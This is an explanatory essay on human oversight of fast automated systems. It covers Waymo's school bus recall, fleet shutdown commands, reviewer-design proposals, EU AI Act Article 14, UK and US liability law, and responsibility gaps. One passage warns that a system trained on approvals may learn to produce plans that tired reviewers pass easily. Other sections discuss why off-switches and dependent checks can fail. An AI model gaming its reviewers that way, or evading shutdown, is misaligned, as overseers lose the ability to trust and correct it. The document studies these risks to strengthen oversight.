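Suppose that failing to brake for a real pedestrian injures someone half the time, that braking would prevent this, and that a needless emergency stop injures someone once in 1,000 times. If the injuries are equally serious, braking does less harm on average whenever the chance that a pedestrian is really there is above about 1 in 500.

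A ship's crew that can't tell an attacker from an airliner faces a very different threshold for firing. The attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors, and the Vincennes killed 290 people when it shot down an airliner. With those death tolls, firing saves lives on average only if the chance of a real attack is above 89 per cent. A commander who gives civilians extra protection would set the threshold higher.

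People can debate and choose such thresholds years in advance, but doing so doesn't make p accurate. The Patriot battery's overly broad criteria in 2003, for example, would have made a missile seem far more likely than it was.

### Instructions that leave something out

The people who write a machine's instructions may overlook a situation or fail to notice that two instructions conflict. Waymo designed its cars to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, but also not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In autumn 2025 some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove past it, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Each instruction was sensible, but the software did not always rank staying stopped above getting out of the way.

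A car's software can also recognise a hazard but respond too weakly. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane it couldn't cross and slow down without stopping.

Adding a rule after each failure is slow. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says the school bus repair was not a total fix because every situation with a bus is different. Ten yes-or-no features could combine in 1,024 ways at a stop, including whether the lights are flashing, the arm is out, a child is visible or the bus is on the far side of the road.

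Engineers can describe in advance every relevant situation for a fuel injector, an example Manheim and Homewood use, but nobody can do this for a city street. A broad instruction such as "avoid danger" covers every situation on the street, but the machine then has to work out what is dangerous.

Better automatic checks won't solve this, because any gap in the instructions will also be a gap in the checks. Ghanem therefore leaves authority over the instructions with the people the system is meant to serve, who are entitled to decide what it ought to do even though they may choose badly.

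### Averages that hide rare harms

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. That could be true even if the cars were dangerous around school buses, because none of the violations had ended in a collision and so none affected the crash rate.

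Even a fault that causes crashes can barely change an average. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance and a driverless fleet has 150, or 85 per cent fewer. If an update causes 5 more crashes, all involving children near school buses, the reduction is still 84.5 per cent. A manager who watches only that figure would probably miss the fault.

Very small numbers create the opposite problem. Waymo reports that in 5.4 million miles of driving in Atlanta, its cars had 86 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, a statistically significant difference. It also reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of the same result. Meanwhile, Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases of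 Waymo cars passing school buses.

Overseers can look for such faults directly by measuring what fraction of the loading school buses a car meets it then passes. Without that rate, people can reach opposite conclusions. Waymo told Axios that it believed its repaired cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse, though he called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis and didn't show his calculations.

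The number of reports also depends on how violations are detected. Koopman explains that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that catch vehicles passing illegally, whereas in Atlanta someone had to see the car. A city with neither cameras nor alert witnesses would have had no reports, even if cars there had passed buses illegally.

### Sixteen million miles

While people look for a fault, the machines keep running:

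miles exposed = miles per week × weeks until every car has the repair

Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If the company takes four weeks to find and repair a fault, its cars drive more than 16 million miles with that fault. This is about 18 human lifetimes of driving, based on Waymo's (2026) comparison of 270 million miles to over 300 lifetimes.

| The fault causes harm once in | Expected harms in four weeks |
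|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 160 |
| 1 million miles | 16 |
| 10 million miles | 1.6 |
| 100 million miles | 0.16 |

The company is unlikely to find a fault like the one in the last row within four weeks, so that row is less reassuring than it looks. At four million miles a week, the first harm would occur after 25 weeks on average. If engineers needed three cases to recognise a pattern, they would wait about a year and a half before starting the repair.

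Releasing software in stages limits the harm from common faults. If 5 per cent of the fleet tries a new version for two weeks, those cars drive 400,000 miles. A fault that causes harm once in 100,000 miles would cause harm about four times in that trial, instead of 160 times in four weeks across the whole fleet. A fault that causes harm once in 10 million miles would probably go unnoticed in the trial and reach every car.

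Koopman reports that only 2 per cent of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras are caught again, so penalties seem to work one driver at a time. In a fleet of autonomous cars, by contrast, a software fault repeats in every car until the company acts, but one good repair corrects them all.

### The school bus recall

The school bus case shows how long this takes. The timeline is based on Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) and later accounts of the investigations.

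| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | The release reaches much of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent repair |
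| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces a review of whether the recall worked |

The August update shows how a change can undo an earlier approval. Waymo's cars already had the feature that kept them from obstructing buses, and the company says it had not caused this behaviour before. The new prediction method made the software judge that a car was in a bus's way when the car should have stayed still. An approval based on the previous version's record no longer applied to the software driving most passengers. Koopman makes the same point about Waymo's earlier safe miles, which different software had driven.

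Ghanem would require a person to approve every retraining or replacement of a model. That approval wouldn't have caught this fault unless somebody had also tested the new version with stopped school buses. Engineers can test every release on a collection of such scenes, but they may not think to include a hazard that the old version handled well.

Eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the repair. Waymo's cars probably drove somewhat less than 30 million miles in that time, since its published totals imply an average of about 3.7 million miles a week between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, when the fleet was growing. Waymo's own monitoring found the first case, and its engineers traced the cause after they noticed violations becoming more frequent. The recall came more than three weeks after the repair and changed nothing in the cars, but it put Waymo's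 explanation on the public record, where the regulator could later test it.

Austin's school district had asked for a much quicker measure, which was for Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so and noted that the district had documented 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the repair was sufficient, Axios reported, although the district had counted five more violations in November.

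The refusal to pause at school times looks worse in hindsight. More violations followed in December and January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes the one in March. A pause would have prevented the violations that happened during school times, including the one involving the remote agent's mistake at 7:55 on a Monday morning. But some passengers would have travelled in ordinary cars instead, and five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning.

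The later investigations haven't established why the violations continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The new review covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that it will look for the causes.

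The timing alone doesn't prove that the repair failed. The remote agent's answer was a different problem from the one the recall covered. The period from the repair to the March violation was more than twice as long as the eight weeks before the repair, and people had started watching for Waymo cars. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

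### When the stop command is dangerous

People who can't repair a machine quickly may still be able to switch it off, but stopping it suddenly can be dangerous. If a manager orders 3,000 robotaxis to stop at once when 1 in 100 is in a junction, on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, 30 cars will stop in dangerous places. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo instead told its cars to pull over and park.

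A fleet needs several stop commands, such as "take no more passengers", "park at the next safe place" and "stop now". The first two rely on the driving software, which may itself have failed. A Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software made it pull over. Someone has to decide beforehand which command suits which fault, since the fleet manager may have only minutes to act and little information.

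A shutdown command also has to reach the system, and a power cut or a jammer can break the link. Ghanem recommends regular drills to time shutdowns, and a shutdown mechanism that is separate from the AI. An attacker who has compromised the AI may also have compromised every check that depends on it, but not an independent switch.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detecting a problem among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Dependence can grow without anyone deciding on it. If most people in a city had given up their cars, officials could hardly switch off its robotaxis during an evacuation. They would have the switch and the authority to use it, but no other acceptable way to move people.

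### Redesign the job, move people up, or refuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate and by shifting blame from the institutions that chose the systems to the people operating them. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before using the algorithm.

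Green wrote about government decisions, such as who gets bail or benefits, which usually leave a person some time to think. His objection is stronger for faster machines, because an overseer who has no time to act provides only reassurance. The difficulty with his remedy is that some evidence comes only from using the system. A small trial with a safety driver can supply some of that evidence, but it can't show the rare cases that appear after millions of miles.

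Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi think designers could do much more for the overseer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that the developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, should give the overseer's needs the same importance as the agent's capability. Their suggestions include:

- asking reviewers, when the stakes are high, what evidence would change their minds;
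- planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them;
- rotating people between tasks and having them practise without AI, to slow the loss of skill;
- separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the machine's work is approved.

They also warn about a feedback loop. If a company treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains its system on those approvals, the system may learn to produce plans that tired people approve easily. Its approval rate would then rise as the quality of oversight fell.

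These measures could improve high-level oversight as well as the approval of single actions. For instance, a company could plant a known fault in a safety report to see whether its release committee notices. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. They did not report testing the measures together, and none of the measures would help someone react in half a second.

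Ghanem and Kazim would move people above the loop when decisions are fast and numerous. Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample of well-bounded actions catches more mistakes than asking people to approve thousands one by one, because people start approving without checking. That is plausible given how people behave when a machine is nearly always right, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. The school bus case suggests that people above the loop also need to be willing to narrow the limits before they know the cause of a problem. A company that loses money by doing so may wait too long.

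The remaining choice is to slow a machine down, restrict it or forbid it. Manheim and Homewood cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general systems. Manheim and Homewood themselves think people should first ask whether meaningful supervision is possible in a particular use. For a car, a ban on one type of road may be enough.

California has used high-level oversight on Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo stopped freeway trips in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News. In November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports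 that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

Restricting a machine does harm if the machine is safer than what replaces it. Waymo estimates that its cars spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million miles, or about 12 people a week at four million miles a week. If that is right, and passengers switched to human drivers, grounding the whole fleet for four weeks would lead to about 50 more injuries. Only a very harmful fault would justify that. Keeping the cars off freeways, or away from schools for two hours a day, loses only part of the safety benefit, so a much smaller danger can justify it.

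California's ban also shifts the burden of proof to Waymo. Its cars can return to the state's freeways only after the company has shown the department that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. During the school bus violations, Waymo's cars kept driving while officials gathered evidence that the company's repair had failed.

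## What the law asks of human overseers and who is held responsible

California's freeway ban targeted Waymo because its cars had no driver. Much of the law on automated systems still either requires a person to oversee the machine or punishes a person after it causes harm. Both approaches work poorly when the machine acts faster than that person can.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

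- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list doesn't mention time. A stop button that takes two seconds to use meets the literal wording even if the system can do irreversible harm in one second. A court could decide that such oversight isn't "effective", but the Act doesn't define that word. EU rules on algorithmic trading are more specific, requiring trading firms to have alerts that sound within five seconds of a problem and a kill function that cancels all their outstanding orders. Knight Capital lost about $850,000 every five seconds, so an alert that fast would have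 given its staff a chance to save most of the $460 million.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that it is hard to set a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A company could plant 50 errors and count how many its overseers catch, but if they caught 40, Article 14 provides no way to decide whether that was enough. Technical standards may help, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the European standards bodies expected to finish them by the last quarter of 2026.

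Article 14 requires people to approve individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for police and border control. A match can usually wait a few minutes to be checked, so lawmakers required human approval where there is time for it.

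### Whether an automatic supervisor would satisfy Article 14

Providers may build oversight measures into a system, and an introductory passage of the Act mentions built-in limits that the system can't override. An automatic supervisor could be one of these measures. But Article 14 makes natural persons the overseers and lists what they must be able to do. On the plain wording, a company can use an automatic supervisor to help its human overseers but not to replace them.

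Suppose an AI system controls batteries on a power grid, and an automated supervisor blocks, within milliseconds, any command that would overload a line. Engineers set the supervisor's limits, receive a report whenever it blocks something, and can disconnect the AI system within a minute. This would probably satisfy Article 14, which requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. If the company assigned nobody and relied on the supervisor alone, it would break Article 14 even if the supervisor never made a mistake. The supervisor would still count towards compliance with Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, which mentions backup and fail-safe plans. No court has tested this interpretation, because the requirements don't apply yet.

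Chiodo and colleagues read "effective" oversight as ruling out arrangements in which a person can only halt the process, and they want the law to require at least that a person makes the final choice. They cite a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice applied data protection law. A lender had relied so heavily on SCHUFA's score that the court treated the result as a solely automated decision, even though a person at the lender was formally involved. The ruling makes it harder for companies to add a person just for show. But a person can't make the final choice when a safeguard has to act in milliseconds, so the proposal suits lending decisions better than power grids.

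Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't clearly oblige deployers, the organisations that use the system, to put into practice the oversight measures that providers must design and describe to them. Deployers must still assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that some of the providers' measures can work for AI agents. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, and an action can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

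### Delayed dates and separate rules for vehicles

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation gives late technical standards and slow-moving national authorities as the main reasons for the delay.

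Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A company that sells a grid controller before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting Article 14, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Because of the exemption, it matters whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

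Most of the fast machines in the earlier examples fall outside Article 14 altogether or come under it only indirectly.

| System | How Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| AI safety component in electricity supply | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles and tractors | Indirectly, through vehicle type-approval law |
| Aircraft, including many civilian drones | Indirectly, through aviation law |
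| Factory robots and other machinery | Indirectly, through new machinery requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Share-trading software | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| Military weapons | Excluded from the Act |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets safety requirements for type approval, the process by which an authority certifies a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, when the Commission writes detailed rules under that regulation for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account", which is a weaker duty than applying them. The Commission could conclude, for example, that a driverless car needs a reliable way to stop itself more than it needs a person who can override its steering.

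Its existing rules for fully automated vehicles already tend in that direction. They let a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre the car proposes or tell it to stop safely, but not drive it. The Commission amended them in March 2026 to cover automated valet parking, in which an empty car parks itself. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment removed a limit on the number of vehicles, so makers can now mass-produce the system.

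### The UK's authorised company

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A level 2 car can't qualify, however well it steers, because its driver must monitor it. The Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it is self-driving.

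Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". They must be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insurance, but they are generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If they need to take over, the car issues a transition demand and must give them enough time to prepare.

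| Stage | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Immune from offences such as dangerous driving or speeding |
| The car has issued a transition demand and the time hasn't run out | Still immune, unless they take control |
| The user has taken control | Responsible as an ordinary driver |
| The time has run out without a response | Immunity ends, but the car must still deal with the situation safely |

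Suppose a car gives its user 10 seconds to take over and hits a cyclist after 6, while it is still driving itself. The user isn't guilty of careless driving for failing to act sooner. This rule fits the evidence on takeover times better than one that requires users to be ready instantly, provided the regulator sets periods long enough for slow responders.

If the company's car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw authorisation, but the company isn't guilty of the offence a driver would have committed. The company does commit a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information, and its senior managers can be guilty too. If a vehicle travels with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on the journey.

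A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove how the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

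### UN, Californian and US federal rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a general regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it is Regulation 185 and covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Unlike Regulation 157, it isn't limited to lane-keeping. Manufacturers must present a safety case (an organised argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and keep monitoring vehicles in use. A new UN regulation normally takes effect a little over six months after adoption unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so this one could apply from early 2027.

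The regulation deals with approving vehicles, and each country still decides who is responsible for a crash. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since July 2022 an amendment has treated that requirement as met when an automated system is driving in line with technical regulations and national law.

Police in California who stopped a driverless car used to have nobody to ticket, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine by itself, but the company must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permit. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official order. A two-minute response is far too slow to prevent a collision,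 but it could have kept many cars out of the dark intersections in San Francisco.

No federal standard limits how many cars one remote agent may assist or how long a stopped car may wait for help. After his office published the companies' answers, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators. He has also objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. Moving their work to the United States would cut the one-way delay by about 100 milliseconds, which matters little when the advice takes seconds. A limit on waiting times would do more to prevent a backlog than moving the staff. A broader House bill, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case.

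### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

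One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots held the nose too high until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and public accounts that blamed only pilot error left that out.

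The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris shows how an organisation can set a person up to fail. Chiodo and colleagues describe an alarm that reported a fire without giving its exact location. The employee on duty, in his third day on the job, had to send a guard up to the attic to check, a climb of about six minutes. The guard went to the wrong building, and nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. The blame is not the guard's alone, because the people who designed the procedure had left everything to two poorly prepared employees.

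### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

The Tempe crash is a harder test of Elish's idea, because the operator did have some control. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In August 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

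The safety driver bore some of the responsibility, because her job was to watch the road and the NTSB thought that doing so would probably have helped. She disputed that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but admitted in her plea that she had endangered Herzberg.

Elish's idea fits the distribution of blame better. Besides the failings already described, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving. The company's decisions made an operator's lapse far more likely to kill someone, yet only the operator faced a criminal charge. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, though no court ruled on the company's share of responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues' claim that civil liability also fell on the operator, while Uber escaped all legal liability, is therefore misleading.

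Other courts have divided the blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held a Tesla driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while the car's Autopilot was on. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

### The responsibility gap

In Tempe there were at least people who could have acted differently. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may sometimes be nobody to blame:

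1. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
2. A machine that learns may do something that its makers and users could neither foresee nor control.
3. If this causes harm, we can't fairly blame anyone for it.

Speed strengthens the second premise, because a person who might have recognised the mistake has no time to stop it. But the first premise is too strong if it requires foreseeing the exact act. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose beside a playground can't foresee which child it will bite, but we still blame them. A company that runs thousands of cars can foresee that its software will sometimes misjudge a pedestrian, and it chooses where and how fast the cars drive. The gap exists mainly where no one could have foreseen even the type of failure and everyone had taken reasonable care.

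Legal systems can also make someone answer for harm without blaming them.

| Who answers | Reason | Where the law takes this approach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | It chose to expose the public to the risk and profits from it | California's notices and permits; UK operator licences; German law, under which a vehicle's keeper pays without being at fault |
| The designer | It controls the software and can correct every copy | The UK's authorised company; the EU's new product liability rules |
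| The insurer | It can pay quickly and spread the cost | The UK's 2018 Act |
| The nearest person | They could have stepped in | The Tempe prosecution; drivers of level 2 cars in most countries |

The EU's product liability rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defect in it can claim without proving that the developer was careless. If the technical evidence is too hard to obtain or explain, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

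Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more a person interacts with a system, the harder it becomes to establish whose input caused a failure. They suggest that courts could borrow from British asbestos cases, in which a worker had several employers and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the cancer. In 2006 judges divided the damages according to how much each employer had added to the risk. Parliament soon changed the law so that a victim could claim the whole amount from any one of them. Under a similar rule, the victim of a robotaxi crash would not have to untangle the roles of the developer, the operator and the remote agent.

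None of these arrangements fully answers Matthias's argument, which is about blame. The philosopher John Danaher calls the remaining problem a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He warns that they could then punish the wrong person, creating another moral crumple zone. The tracing condition for weapons is meant to prevent the gap by requiring that someone understand the system and accept responsibility before anyone uses it.

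### Whether liability works as oversight

Courts act after harm, but the prospect of paying damages can change what a company does beforehand. Suppose a fault kills one person per 100 million miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week would cause about two such deaths a year. If each death cost the company $20 million, it would have a financial reason to spend up to $40 million a year on preventing them. If it expected to pay in only half the cases, that limit would fall to $20 million.

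The threat of punishment prevents accidents only if the people threatened can reduce the risk. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Fear of prison may persuade a safety driver to put away a phone, but it can't make anyone concentrate on an empty road for hours or react to an alert in 0.2 seconds. Uber could have restored the second operator or sounded the alert earlier, so holding the company liable had a better chance of preventing the crash.

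Liability also does little about dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet injured anyone. Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin without hitting a child, so there was no victim who could sue. Regulators can act on such behaviour if they know about it. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within 22 days, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and in November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

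The Tempe prosecution took much longer. The judge sentenced Vasquez more than five years after Herzberg's death and two and a half years after Uber sold its self-driving unit.
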